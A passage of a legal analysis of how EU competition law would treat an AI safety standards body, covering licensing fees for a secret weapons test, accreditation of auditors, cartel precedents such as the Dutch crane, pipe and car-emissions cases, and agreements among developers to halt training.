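The Commission mostly leaves pricing to the parties. A standards body does not have to check whether its participants' licence fees are FRAND (paragraph 459), and the parties can take disputes to a court or an arbitrator (paragraph 462). IP Europe, which represents patent owners, argued similarly in its comments on draft British guidance that once a voluntary commitment ensures effective access on FRAND terms, the rules on agreements should not apply to licensing negotiations, which take place outside standard-setting. Separating standard-setting from licensing is sensible for telecoms patents, but it does not work if the standards body itself owns the test questions and sets the price, because the body is then the licensor.

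In a dispute, the fee should bear a reasonable relationship to the economic value of the intellectual property (paragraph 460). The Commission would ignore a product's market success if that success is unrelated to the technology. To estimate the value, it suggests looking at what the owner charged before the industry adopted the standard, or at the price of the next best alternative at that time. Paragraph 461 adds comparisons with other licensees and with similar standards, expert opinions, and a calculation that values all the relevant rights together and then divides the total among their owners.

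In an invented example, the standards body charges developers a yearly fee to use the weapons test's questions and grading software, separate from the cost of running the test. A large developer earns €10 billion a year from the models concerned and a small one earns €5 million. Before the body adopted its test, a university offered an equally good set of questions for €200,000 a year.

| Fee | Large developer pays | Small developer pays |
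|---|---|---|
| Flat fee of €500,000 | €500,000 (0.005% of revenue) | €500,000 (10% of revenue) |
| 0.01% of revenue | €1,000,000 | €500 |
| 1% of revenue, up to €200,000 | €200,000 (0.002% of revenue) | €50,000 (1% of revenue) |

The flat fee may be discriminatory even though everyone pays the same for the same questions. Equal treatment in EU law also means not treating different situations alike without good reason, and a fee equal to 10% of the small developer's revenue could keep it out altogether. The fee is also hard to call reasonable for either company, because both could have had the university's questions for €200,000. The other €300,000 looks like a charge for customers now insisting on this particular test.

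A fee of 0.01% of revenue would raise almost exactly the same total, and the small developer could easily afford it, but the large developer would pay five times the price of the alternative. The large developer could object that its revenue comes from a good model and a big sales force, which are unrelated to the questions.

The capped fee would be the easiest to defend, because both companies would pay under the same published formula and neither would pay more than the alternative cost. The small developer would still pay a larger share of its revenue, but non-discrimination does not require the body to equalise those shares.

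Any fee based on revenue also needs a clear definition of revenue. Some chipmakers feared that Rambus could calculate its royalty on the price of a whole computer instead of the memory chip inside it. Rambus then clarified that only the chip's price would count. For the weapons test, the equivalent would be revenue from the tested models. If the body used total revenue instead, Google's fee would also be based on its advertising revenue.

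A simpler solution might be to share the cost of producing the questions. The Commission doubts that cost-based methods suit patents, because research costs are hard to attribute to a particular patent and such methods may distort incentives to innovate. Both concerns are weaker here, since the body knows what it paid the biologists and does not need a profit to commission another set of questions. But founders who have paid for the test through membership fees should be able to show that outsiders are not paying more than their share.

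Whatever the formula, announcing the maximum fee before adopting the test would be wise. Under paragraph 474, a body can generally have patent owners disclose their most restrictive licensing terms in advance, so that drafters can compare the likely cost of each option. The same reasoning supports announcing the price of a question set. The announcement must not be used to disguise an agreement on the price of AI models or rival tests.

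### What existing bodies do

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for websites and browsers, wants anyone to be able to implement its community groups' specifications without paying royalties. Contributors license their copyright in their contributions, and any essential patents that cover them, royalty-free. According to the W3C's summary of its policy, they can opt out within 45 days of contributing. This resembles the early exclusion that the Commission allows, and the short deadline means that other companies soon know whether a contributor has opted out.

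The provenance coalition C2PA uses contracts from the Joint Development Foundation, an American organisation that provides ready-made legal structures for standards projects. A company that leaves C2PA remains bound by its patent licensing commitments for material that was in a draft 45 days before it left, unless it has validly excluded the patent, so it cannot escape those commitments simply by resigning just before a standard is adopted. Under the contracts, nothing members share in the project is confidential, although they need approval to make it public. That suits a file format, but people drafting an AI safety test about weapons would need to keep their questions largely confidential.

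C2PA also shows that access can depend on certificates as well as patents or secrets. To conform to its specification, a product that creates provenance records must sign them with a certificate from an authority on C2PA's trust list, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*. C2PA says the product must pass a conformance and security evaluation before it can get a certificate. A camera maker with the specification and every necessary patent licence still could not produce a conforming product if it could not get a certificate.

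Fair access to certificates therefore matters as much as a good patent policy. C2PA (2025) describes its conformance programme as open to the public, and any certificate authority that meets its written requirements can join the trust list. Until shortly before then, C2PA kept an unofficial internal list, which would have made it much harder for a rejected company to show discrimination.

SAFA has published no policy on access or intellectual property. It could copy the W3C's royalty-free licences for its documents and C2PA's rule on departing members, but neither body offers a precedent for handling secret questions. AILuminate is a closer precedent, but a leak of its prompts would mostly spoil the benchmark, whereas a leak of SAFA's weapons questions could help someone build a weapon.

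### Why the ruling on free access to EU standards does not help

Developers might hope to get the weapons test free of charge under a judgment of 5 March 2024, *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P). Two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. A European standards body writes harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and a product that follows them is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The Commission refused to provide the copies in order to protect the standards body's commercial interests, including its copyright.

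The Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosure. According to Kanevskaia's *Is it really all about the money*, the Court ruled this way because harmonised standards become part of EU law once EU legislation incorporates them, and people should therefore be able to read them for free. The formal European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC read the judgment more narrowly, and their *ECJ* (2024) stresses that copyright protection of harmonised standards was "not in question".

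On either reading, the judgment does not apply to a private AI standard. The two organisations relied on a regulation that gives the public access to documents held by EU institutions, and a test held by a Californian non-profit is not such a document. Passing the weapons test also does not create a presumption of compliance with EU law, and the test is not part of the law even if customers treat it as compulsory. A developer that cannot get the questions has to rely on Article 101, or on Article 102 if the owner of the questions is dominant.

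If the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to turn the weapons test into a harmonised standard under the AI Act, the public would have a strong claim to read the method and the pass mark. The questions themselves would probably stay secret, because the EU regulation on public access to documents requires EU institutions to refuse access when disclosure would undermine public security, even if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

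## What changes if the body also tests models and approves auditors?

An organisation that keeps the 400 questions secret also has to run them on other companies' models, a service that other auditors may want to sell. EU competition law treats writing the weapons test and controlling who may run it as separate activities, and the four conditions of the safe harbour deal only with the writing.

### A second market

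In paragraph 477 of the Horizontal Guidelines, the European Commission accepts that a mark or logo can spread the use of a standard because customers can see which products comply. It adds in the same paragraph that agreements for testing and certification go beyond the main aim of defining the standard and generally affect "a distinct market".

For the weapons test, the sellers in that market might be specialist evaluators such as METR, and the buyers would be developers. The six signatories of the White House accord are already due to hire auditors, and each can choose its own. If they agreed on a list of acceptable auditors, any firm missing from it would lose access to six of the largest customers.

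Under paragraph 484, an agreement that gives certain bodies the exclusive right to test compliance may restrict competition, but companies can justify the exclusivity for a certain period, for example to recover significant start-up costs. The agreement should then include safeguards, and the only one the Commission names is a fee that is reasonable and proportionate to the cost of testing. This is stricter than the rule for patents, where a royalty should reflect the technology's economic value, because a tester with exclusive rights should not base its fee on how much a pass is worth to the developer.

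The Commission placed this paragraph in its discussion of Article 101(3), so if exclusivity restricts competition, the companies that agreed to it have to prove that they needed it.

### The Dutch crane certificate

A footnote to paragraph 484 cites a case about mobile cranes. Dutch crane-hire firms often rented cranes from each other, because customers ordered at short notice and a crane could work only within about 50 kilometres. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 29 November 1995* (1995) describes how their trade association, FNK, started a certification foundation called SCK in 1984. Certification was voluntary, but a firm that wanted a certificate had to show that it paid its taxes, had insurance and employed competent operators. SCK also checked technical aspects of the cranes.

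In January 1991, SCK banned the companies it certified from hiring extra cranes from uncertified firms. Shell and the Dutch railways already had internal instructions to use only certified firms, so a firm without a certificate could lose large customers as well as work from other crane companies. Eleven firms complained to the Commission a year later. A Dutch court suspended the ban, but SCK reinstated it on the day an appeal court overturned that order. SCK withdrew the ban in November 1993 after losing again.

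The Commission agreed that such a ban might not restrict competition if the certification system was completely open, independent and transparent and accepted equivalent guarantees from other systems. It found that SCK's system was not completely open and did not accept equivalent guarantees.

Until 1987, only FNK members could apply for a certificate, and FNK admitted only firms established in the Netherlands. From then until 1992, non-members paid roughly three times as much as members. Foreign firms also had to join the Dutch commercial register until May 1993, and every certified firm had to use FNK's general conditions, including its terms on prices, until October 1993.

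As for equivalence, the Dutch government had already designated an inspection body, Keboma, to test cranes. A crane with only Keboma's approval met every legal requirement, yet SCK-certified firms could not hire it. SCK offered to accept certificates from other qualified institutions. The Commission replied that this would change little, because Keboma did not count as qualified.

SCK asked for an exemption, arguing that the ban was the only effective way to guarantee quality. The Commission refused because SCK's requirements were almost identical to those in Dutch law, which public authorities already enforced. A certified firm could also have checked another company's inspection papers before hiring its crane, and the scheme had continued to work without the ban.

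The Commission fined SCK ECU 300,000 for the ban and FNK ECU 11.5 million for a separate system of recommended prices (the ECU was the forerunner of the euro). In *Stichting Certificatie Kraanverhuurbedrijf (SCK) and Federatie van Nederlandse Kraanbedrijven (FNK) v Commission* (1997), the Court of First Instance upheld both findings of infringement and FNK's fine, but cut SCK's fine to ECU 100,000 because the original exceeded SCK's annual turnover. The court treated SCK as an undertaking in its own right because SCK set its own criteria and issued certificates for a fee.

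A Dutch council had accredited SCK under European standards for certification bodies, but the Commission held that this did not authorise it to breach competition law. The judges also noted the minutes of a 1983 FNK meeting, where one participant welcomed the idea of a certification institute because it "should have an effect on prices". If engineers write similar emails about an AI safety label, those emails may be used as evidence in court.

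ACM, the Dutch competition authority, describes a similar scheme, a register of temporary employment agencies that excluded foreign agencies between 1998 and 2001 even if they met its criteria. The excluded agencies could not supply staff to registered agencies, which made up about two thirds of the Dutch industry.

The weapons test could add more to existing law than SCK's certificate did, because few countries require anything similar. But the Court of First Instance held that a system that is not open and does not accept equivalent guarantees is incompatible with what is now Article 101(1), even if it improves on the law. Developers running such a system would then need an exemption. The closest equivalent to the hiring ban would be an agreement among developers to use only auditors their own body had approved. To defend it, they would have to show that any competent auditor could get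 approval and that they accepted equivalent audits.

### Speed skating and football

SCK did not hire out cranes itself, but two judgments of 21 December 2023 concern bodies that both compete in a market and decide who else may enter it.

The International Skating Union (ISU) organises the world championships in speed skating and figure skating. Its rules also required other organisers to get its approval for international events, and skaters who took part in unapproved events risked severe penalties. Two professional speed skaters complained, and in 2017 the Commission found a restriction of competition by object. The Court of Justice of the EU agreed in *International Skating Union v European Commission and Others* (2023). The ISU had a conflict of interest because it could use its power of approval to keep out competing events, however good they were.

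The Court did not forbid sports bodies to hold such a power, but it required limits on its use:

- clear and precise criteria that everyone can read before the body applies them
- decisions that do not discriminate
- objective and proportionate penalties
- fair procedures, including time limits that do not keep competitors out of the market
- effective review.

The second case, *European Superleague* (C-333/21), concerned FIFA and UEFA, the world and European football federations. The federations organise competitions and, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *The FIFA and UEFA rules on prior approval of interclub football competitions* (2023), had also given themselves the power to approve new competitions between clubs. The law firm Van Bael & Bellis (2024) summarises the ruling as finding that such rules infringe Articles 101 and 102, and the freedom to provide services, when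 no framework ensures that they are transparent, objective, non-discriminatory and proportionate. The Court did not decide that the federations had to approve the Super League.

### How far the rule carries to AI

Weatherill (2024), a professor of EU law at Oxford, writes that the principle is "not specific to sport" and covers any body that acts as a gatekeeper, whether its power comes from public law or from private market power. The judgment's wording supports this. A passage quoted by A22 Sports, the company promoting the Super League, refers to the power to decide "de jure or even de facto" which other undertakings may enter a market.

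*International Skating Union, European Super League and Royal Antwerp* (Kluwer Competition Law Blog, 2024) notes that the Court relied on an earlier case about the Portuguese association of chartered accountants. That association required its members to take training courses, sold courses itself and decided which other providers could offer them. Other providers had to apply at least three months before a course began, which made it hard for them to react to new demand. SAFA would be in much the same position if it sold tests and also certified rival testers.

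The rule may not apply to every AI standards body. An organiser cannot hold a race without skaters, but a developer can still sell a model that fails a voluntary test. The rule would have little force against SAFA until enough banks, insurers or governments insisted on SAFA's approval that it controlled market access in practice.

The ISU also ran competitions itself, whereas SAFA would not sell models. Its founders would sell them, however, and Article 101 applies to decisions they take through an association. The 2023 judgments still do not settle whether a body that only serves competitors has the same conflict of interest as one that competes. The accountants' case makes the rule easier to apply to auditors than to developers.

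| SAFA's role | Conflict of interest | Does the gatekeeping rule apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Only writes standards | Founders write rules for their rivals | Probably not; the four conditions are the main protection |
| Certifies auditors | Founders help decide who may inspect them | Arguably, if customers insist on certified auditors |
| Tests models | Founders pay for the examination of their rivals | Arguably, if customers insist on a pass |
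| Certifies auditors and sells tests | SAFA approves its own competitors | Very probably, if auditors need its approval to find work |

Safety might justify stricter entry requirements than sport does. An auditor that cannot keep test questions about anthrax secure should not receive them. But a safety purpose does not excuse vague criteria, since SAFA could write down its security requirements and let an outsider check whether it applied them equally.

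### SAFA as certifier and tester

SAFA plans to certify auditors who examine laboratories as well as those who examine models, 金融界 reports. Whether SAFA should also run tests is undecided. 李 adds that some members of the working group doubt that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has enough resources for increasingly complex testing, and some want to add evaluations to those CAISI already runs. A shortage of testers is a good reason for SAFA to open a testing laboratory, but a poor reason to give that laboratory exclusive rights.

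The simplest way for the body to avoid the worst conflict is to certify auditors or sell tests, but not both. EU law already applies this principle to public accreditation. Under a 2008 regulation, a national accreditation body must be non-profit and may not offer the services for which it accredits others.

Separating the roles would not make SAFA financially independent. The developers would still pay for most of its work, and a body that depends on three companies may hesitate to fail their models. Such leniency is mainly a danger to the public, but it also distorts competition if SAFA holds outsiders to a higher standard. Members could commit their contributions for several years, so that none could withdraw funding after a bad result.

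Developers should also not appoint the people who decide on individual models and auditors. Until 1994, FNK filled half the seats on SCK's board through binding recommendations, and the board decided by simple majority. The European Commission concluded that the board could not in practice take a decision without FNK's approval. Limiting SAFA's founders to half the board seats would therefore not make SAFA independent.

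Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid because there are so few experts. Beth Barnes, a possible scientific adviser to SAFA, runs METR, which would be an obvious applicant for certification. Paul Christiano, another candidate, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. Both know the subject well, but each would need to stay out of decisions about organisations they have ties to.

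SAFA also needs to define independence for auditors. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long been concerned about AI risk. A rule against auditors with an "agenda" would let SAFA reject almost anyone. Financial ties would be easier to check, such as owning shares in a developer or earning more than, say, a fifth of the auditor's income from one.

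Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the techniques for evaluating them, so the requirements for auditors should leave room for new methods. If SAFA certified only auditors that used its founders' preferred method, it could keep a better one off the market. It could instead require auditors to show that their method detects dangerous abilities in a set of trial models.

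**Public institutes.** CAISI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the EU's AI Office can all evaluate models. If one of them had tested a model for biological risks as thoroughly as the weapons test does, and SAFA still insisted on its own test, SAFA would repeat SCK's mistake with Keboma. SAFA would only have to accept an equivalent guarantee, so if an institute had questioned the model but run no trial with volunteers, SAFA could reasonably require that trial. If an institute is unwilling to publish a result or call it a pass, the developer could authorise it to send its findings to SAFA in confidence.

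**Appeals.** An auditor that waits nine months for a decision may miss the chance to audit a whole generation of models, so SAFA needs to set deadlines for its decisions as well as give written reasons. It should hear an auditor before announcing a suspension. SCK advertised suspensions in the trade press, a practice the Commission called extremely damaging to the firms concerned.

SAFA might prefer to send disputes to private arbitration, as the ISU did when it gave exclusive jurisdiction to the Court of Arbitration for Sport in Lausanne. The Court of Justice of the EU held that when such arbitration is compulsory, the court reviewing the award must be able to enforce EU competition law and refer questions to the Court of Justice. A Californian court cannot refer such questions, so SAFA should let parties take disputes about the European market to a court in the EU.

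### The example standard with one tester

Suppose the five developers give a single organisation the exclusive right to run the weapons test. It spends €12 million on a secure laboratory and runs 20 tests a year at a cost of €2 million each. Spreading the laboratory's cost over three years adds €200,000 to each test, so a fee of €2.2 million would cover both costs. If the organisation charged €3 million instead, it would collect €20 million a year above its running costs and recover the €12 million in about seven months. It could not then use the laboratory's cost to justify three years of exclusivity.

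Security is a better argument for a single tester. If five organisations held the test questions and each had a 2% chance of leaking them in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 9.6% (1 − 0.98⁵). Paragraph 484 gives start-up costs only as an example, so developers could rely on this risk too. They would have to explain why a less restrictive precaution, such as giving each tester different questions, would not work.

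Exclusivity also creates a queue. If the laboratory can run three tests at once and six developers each submit a model at the same time, three of them wait another six weeks. The organisation should allocate places in order of application, with no priority for the founders. The developers would have a reasonable case for a few years of exclusivity if the organisation followed that rule, charged a cost-based fee, set a fixed end date, allowed independent appeals and accepted equivalent tests. A permanent monopoly would be much harder to defend, even if the weapons test met all four conditions of the safe harbour.

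### The example standard with open accreditation

In the alternative version, any auditor can apply to run the test. Applicants must employ qualified biologists, pass a security inspection and have no significant financial ties to a developer. An independent panel decides within 60 days, and rejected applicants can appeal. Four auditors qualify and set their own fees. Developers can also submit an equivalent result from a public institute.

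This version carries much less legal risk, but developers may choose the most lenient auditor. The panel could send the same trial model to all four auditors each year and publish the differences in their results. An auditor that repeatedly missed dangerous abilities would lose its accreditation after a hearing. Assigning auditors by lot would remove the developers' choice but give auditors little reason to compete on price.

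The developers could also divide the test. One organisation would hold the 400 questions and run them on every model, while accredited auditors competed to organise the trials with volunteers. Exclusivity would then cover only the questions, where a leak would do the most harm. The auditors would still need strict security for the laboratory tasks and the volunteers' plans.

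## When is a safety standard treated as a cartel?

An accreditation scheme can be illegal even if it is open and fairly priced. If the five developers used their meetings about auditors to agree on what to charge for model access, the safe harbour would not protect them, because it does not cover restrictions of competition by object. Paragraphs 446 and 447 of the Horizontal Guidelines describe how a standard can become part of such a restriction.

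Under paragraph 446, companies restrict competition by object when they use a standard as part of a broader agreement to shut out actual or potential competitors. The European Commission's examples include pressure on third parties and collusion among established producers to keep a new technology out of an existing standard. If the five developers left a newcomer's safeguard out of their weapons test because they honestly but wrongly concluded that it did not work, the newcomer would probably have to show that the omission harmed competition. The newcomer would not have to show this if they left the safeguard out as part of an agreement to keep the newcomer off the market.

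Under paragraph 447, companies must not use the advance announcement of licensing terms as cover for fixing the price of finished products or competing technologies. Each filter maker could therefore tell the drafters the most it would charge, but the makers would not be allowed to agree on a minimum price of €100,000.

### Pipes: a standard that held back a cheaper product

District heating systems carry hot water from a central plant to buildings through insulated underground pipes. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 21 October 1998* (1999), four Danish producers of these pipes formed a cartel in about November 1990 and, with other producers, had extended it to the whole European Community by late 1994. The members divided markets by quota, fixed prices and rigged bids until at least March or April 1996, about nine months after the Commission's inspectors first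 visited them.

One member, Løgstør, had developed a continuous production process that it said cut costs by 15 to 20%. Its pipes had a thinner jacket and less insulating foam. Competitors using the older process insisted on the existing requirements for jacket thickness and foam density, and argued that Løgstør's pipes did not comply. In July 1993 a senior official at ABB, the largest producer, warned internally that accepting the new process would shrink the market by 10 to 15%, "and none of us will become richer". ABB was preparing to sell such pipes too, but told its companies to speak against them until its own were ready. In August 1994 Løgstør promised the industry's trade association that it would stop selling non-standard pipes.

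The cartel also wanted the association to examine whether Powerpipe, the only substantial outsider, could be kept out of a German project on technical grounds. Powerpipe complained to the Commission in January 1995. The Commission imposed fines totalling ECU 92.2 million, including ECU 70 million for ABB.

This is an imperfect precedent for standards, because the price fixing and quotas would have been illegal even without any misuse of norms. The decision mentions the norms in its opening summary but not in its formal list of the infringement's main characteristics. The case is more useful as a guide to evidence. If developers rejected a cheap safeguard as unsafe while secretly preparing to adopt it, their own emails would be strong evidence against them.

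### Detergents: an environmental initiative that led to price fixing

The pipe makers used standards to support a cartel they already had. The makers of washing powder started with a legitimate project, run through their trade association, AISE, to reduce the dose and weight of powder and the packaging around it. The European Commission (2011) found that the cartel grew out of this project, although the project neither envisaged nor required discussions about prices.

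Competition commissioner Joaquín Almunia explained in the trade magazine Happi that Henkel, Procter & Gamble and Unilever agreed to protect their market shares and not to lower prices when they made packages smaller, and that they later agreed to raise prices. Smaller packages save money on materials and transport, and competition would normally lead companies to pass some of that saving on to customers.

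The cartel covered eight countries and lasted from 7 January 2002 to 8 March 2005, according to Agence Europe's *Procter & Gamble and Unilever are fined* (2011). Procter & Gamble had to pay €211.2 million and Unilever €104 million. Henkel paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel.

For AI developers, the equivalent of the smaller package is the cost of testing. They may all need to recover the €2 million per model that the weapons test costs, but each must decide alone whether to raise its prices. The Guidelines treat an agreement on how to pass on the costs of a sustainability standard as a restriction by object, and there is no obvious reason to treat a safety standard differently.

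### Car Emissions: agreeing not to do better than the law required

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to breathe. Many diesel cars clean their exhaust by injecting AdBlue, a urea solution that the driver has to refill. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, held technical meetings about these systems. According to the European Commission's letter to the companies, *Case AT.40178* (2021), they coordinated the size of AdBlue tanks and the distance a car could travel between refills from 25 June 2009 to 1 October 2014. They also exchanged their assumptions about average AdBlue consumption.

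The Commission found that the carmakers' collusion on emissions cleaning could restrict competition to clean exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. EUbusiness' *EU fines Daimler, VW EUR 875m for colluding on emissions cleaning* reports that it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875,189,000 in total. Daimler, which had reported the cartel, paid no fine.

This case is the most relevant of the four to AI because it involved no price fixing. Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory* notes that the Commission had never before relied on a restriction of technical development as its theory of harm, and that it therefore reduced the fines by an extra 20%. The BMW Group's *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers* says that BMW consistently built larger tanks than the working groups had agreed, and that the Commission recognised this. BMW still had to pay a fine because the agreement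 was a restriction by object.

The same letter lists eight other kinds of cooperation that the Commission's competition department saw no reason to investigate further. The last column of the table gives possible AI equivalents.

| What the carmakers did | Reasons for not objecting | AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Developed a software platform for dosing AdBlue | Each company configured it for its own cars | Shared evaluation software |
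| Focused joint development on liquid systems | They could still develop and sell other technologies | Joint research on one kind of filter |
| Standardised the filler neck | Any bottle or pump would fit, which saved money | A common file format for test results |
| Wrote joint specifications for parts | These set minimum quality, which each company could exceed | Minimum requirements for safeguards |
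| Discussed quality standards for AdBlue | Suppliers could sell one product for all cars | Quality requirements for test questions |
| Discussed warnings to refill the tank | Customers did not seem to choose cars by their warnings | Common warnings to users |
| Discussed a refilling network | Cars needed one, and companies shared demand data only in anonymous, aggregated form | Planning enough laboratories for testing |
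| Prepared a common position on future laws | They limited it to influencing legislation | Joint lobbying on AI law |

The letter does not bind the Commission as a decision would, and the comparison with AI does not always hold. For example, customers may well choose a model by how often it warns them or refuses to answer, so common rules on warnings would need more care than common rules on a dashboard light.

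### Recycling: agreeing to keep quiet

On 1 April 2025 the Commission fined 15 carmakers and their European association, ACEA, about €458 million because the carmakers had coordinated to avoid paying companies to recycle old cars. EUbusiness' *Brussels fines manufacturers EUR 458m over car recycling cartel* reports that they also agreed not to compete in advertising how much of a car could be recycled, and not to disclose the recycled materials in new cars. Delano, a Luxembourg news outlet, reports that the cartel ran from 2002 to 2017 and that ACEA was fined €500,000 of the total for facilitating the coordination.

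The refusal to pay recyclers was a conventional buyers' cartel, so we can infer little from the size of the EU fine about the penalty for an agreement on advertising alone. But the British authority treated the silence about green credentials as a separate infringement. It fined the companies £77.7 million for both infringements and called the silence a "gentleman's agreement", according to Morningstar's *UK CMA fines carmakers GBP78 million over green ad, recycling cartel*.

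Mercedes-Benz, as Daimler is now called, revealed this cartel too. Agence Europe's *European Commission fines 15 car manufacturers and ACEA €458 million* reports that the company avoided an EU fine of €35 million by doing so. Developers considering a secret pact would have to trust every other member not to reveal it.

### Floors and ceilings

The joint specifications for car parts set a minimum that each company could exceed. The agreement on tanks in effect set a maximum, because it discouraged each company from doing better than its rivals. The Guidelines now make the same distinction for sustainability standards. Under paragraph 548, competitors restrict competition by object if they agree to limit technological development to the legal minimum.

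A minimum standard can still do harm. The minimum jacket thickness for heating pipes kept a cheaper pipe off the market. A limit on heat loss would have let Løgstør show that its thinner jacket was good enough. Developers should therefore specify what a safeguard must achieve and leave its design open.

The weapons test sets a minimum as long as members can test more widely and build safer models than it requires. If one developer wanted to add questions about chemical weapons, and the others persuaded it not to so that customers would not expect the same of them, they would have turned the minimum into a maximum. Whether members can bind themselves to run the minimum test is a separate issue, which concerns the safe harbour's third condition.

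A promise not to advertise better safety would be much like the carmakers' agreement to stay silent about recycling. Developers might have legitimate reasons for it, since safety claims are hard to check and exaggerated ones could mislead customers. But the promise would remove much of the reward for doing better than the test requires. A narrower rule requiring any developer that cites its result to publish the whole score, including the parts it did badly on, would deal with misleading claims. The developers could also agree to keep dangerous details secret, such as which questions a model answered correctly.

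A common release date would be very difficult to defend because it has no technical purpose and removes the uncertainty about when rivals will launch. The six weeks of testing are different because each developer chooses when to start. Developers could probably also agree on a date for publishing a security flaw that affects several of their models, since this would delay information useful to attackers without delaying a product.

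### Agreeing to stop training

The hardest clause to classify is a promise by all members to stop training larger models once one of them crosses a capability threshold. Unlike the carmakers' agreement, which held back cleaner exhaust, this promise would be meant to protect people by holding back a dangerous capability. But customers pay for capability, and Article 101(1) expressly mentions agreements that limit or control production, technical development or investment.

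The closest precedent is *Beef Industry Development Society* (C-209/07, 2008). Ireland's ten main beef processors had far more capacity than they needed and planned to cut the industry's total by about 25%. The Court of Justice held that the plan restricted competition by object, even if the companies only wanted to rescue an industry in crisis. If AI developers jointly halted training, they would similarly limit what they could sell in future.

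The developers could argue that their context is different because the Irish processors were not trying to prevent a disaster. A court would have to take this argument seriously, because context counts. The argument would be stronger if the halt were short, covered only the dangerous ability and ended when an outside expert confirmed that a safeguard worked. An indefinite halt by companies with 80% of the market would probably be a restriction by object, and the developers would then have to prove its benefits under Article 101(3).

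It would be legally safer for the companies to agree on how to measure the threshold and let each one decide how to respond, or to jointly ask legislators to impose a halt on everyone.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

The first lawsuit over an alleged pact to slow AI development is *Buist v. Anthropic*, a US case against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok. Four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed it on 18 September 2026 in the federal court for the Northern District of California, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026). They want to represent paid subscribers across the country.

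The users say that the companies reached their agreement largely in public on 12 September. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei published an essay that day urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down, and that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis each responded that they agreed. The users argue that subscribers get less for their money if rivals agree to progress more slowly than they would under competition. They do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or for an antitrust exemption.

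Amodei had anticipated the legal problem and suggested in the essay that the US government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption before starting work.

The case was eleven weeks old in early December 2026, and the court does not appear to have ruled on its merits. The users may struggle to prove a loss because they sued only six days after the essay appeared.

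The complaint is of little help in interpreting Article 101. It contains one side's allegations, concerns American subscribers, and was brought under American law, which has no separate exemption like Article 101(3). It also does not challenge a safety standard. Even if the users won, the ruling would not bind the Commission or a European court, though both might be interested in emails that the companies had to disclose in California.

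An EU authority would also judge public statements by its own rules. Under paragraph 416 of the Guidelines, a company may restrict competition by object if it publicly tells competitors how to act, or how it will react to what they do, in a statement that does not clearly benefit customers. Calling for legislation is ordinary lobbying, but writing "We will delay our next model if you delay yours" would be much riskier, even in a public essay.

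### Keeping drafting meetings clean

The collusion that paragraph 442 warns about can begin with a technical question, without anyone proposing a cartel. For example, the drafters of the weapons test might discuss whether six weeks is too long, and an engineer might object that her company cannot spare that much time in March. Her competitors would then know that her company plans a spring launch.

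Trial runs create a similar problem. To set a sensible pass mark, the drafters need to see how real models perform, but the scores of an unreleased model reveal what it can do. The European Commission says that exchanging information about future product characteristics, future production capacity or commercial strategy has restricted competition by object in past cases. For an AI developer, production capacity would include computing power. A single conversation can be enough, because the nature of the contact matters more than how often it happens. The drafters could avoid most of this risk by trying out the test on models that are already on sale.

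As a precaution, companies usually have a competition lawyer approve a written agenda before they meet. The lawyer attends the meeting and stops any discussion of prices, launch dates or customers. The companies send safety engineers and biologists instead of people who set prices, and someone takes accurate minutes. If a forbidden topic comes up anyway, a participant should object, have the objection recorded and leave. Under EU case law, a company that listens in silence may be liable along with the one that spoke.

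An independent secretariat can collect the information that the drafters need. Each developer might tell the secretariat in confidence how many tests it expects to run next year, so that the secretariat can report whether there are enough laboratories. In one of its examples, the Commission suggests using a consultancy that signs a non-disclosure agreement with each company and returns only aggregated data. Even aggregated data can reveal too much when there are few companies. In another example, the Commission warns that such data could help three companies that share 80% of a stable, concentrated market to collude. The AI market changes much faster, but the five developers would be wise to ask only whether there are enough laboratories, not how many tests are planned in total.

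None of this works if the participants want to evade it. The pipe producers kept cartel business out of their trade association's meetings and discussed it elsewhere afterwards. The secretariat also has to be willing to refuse its members, because an association can be liable for helping them coordinate, as ACEA's fine shows.

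## Can a standard that misses a condition still be lawful?

Even if the five developers keep prices and launch dates out of their meetings, they could miss a condition of the safe harbour, for example by closing the drafting committee or making the weapons test compulsory. Their agreement could still be lawful. Unless it is a restriction by object, it breaches Article 101(1) only if it appreciably harms competition. Even then, the developers can try to prove under Article 101(3) that its benefits outweigh the harm. They would have to put a value on lowering the risk of an attack that will probably never happen, and no EU court appears to have valued such a benefit.

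### Does the standard harm competition?

Under paragraph 463 of the Horizontal Guidelines, the assessment must cover the standard's likely effects on the markets concerned and take account of how the industry works. Speed matters a great deal in AI because rivals may overtake a new model within months, whereas a maker of washing machines could wait six weeks with little harm.

A standard can do more harm if most of the industry uses it, so the market share of the products based on it matters under paragraph 472. Nobody knows that share while the standard is being drafted. The European Commission therefore accepts the participants' market shares as a proxy if the participants both contribute technology and sell the final product, since such companies usually want to use the standard they helped to write. The five developers make 80% of EU sales, so an authority would start from an expected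 uptake of about 80%.

Market shares can overstate or understate how widely the test will be used. Two of the five might join only to monitor the others and never run the test. A group of universities that sells no models has a market share of zero, yet every large customer might ask for its test. Once the test exists, purchasing conditions and public tenders will be better evidence than market shares.

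A high market share does not prove harm either. The Commission points out that standards often work better when more of the industry takes part, so a share that would be worrying in a price agreement may only reflect a standard's usefulness.

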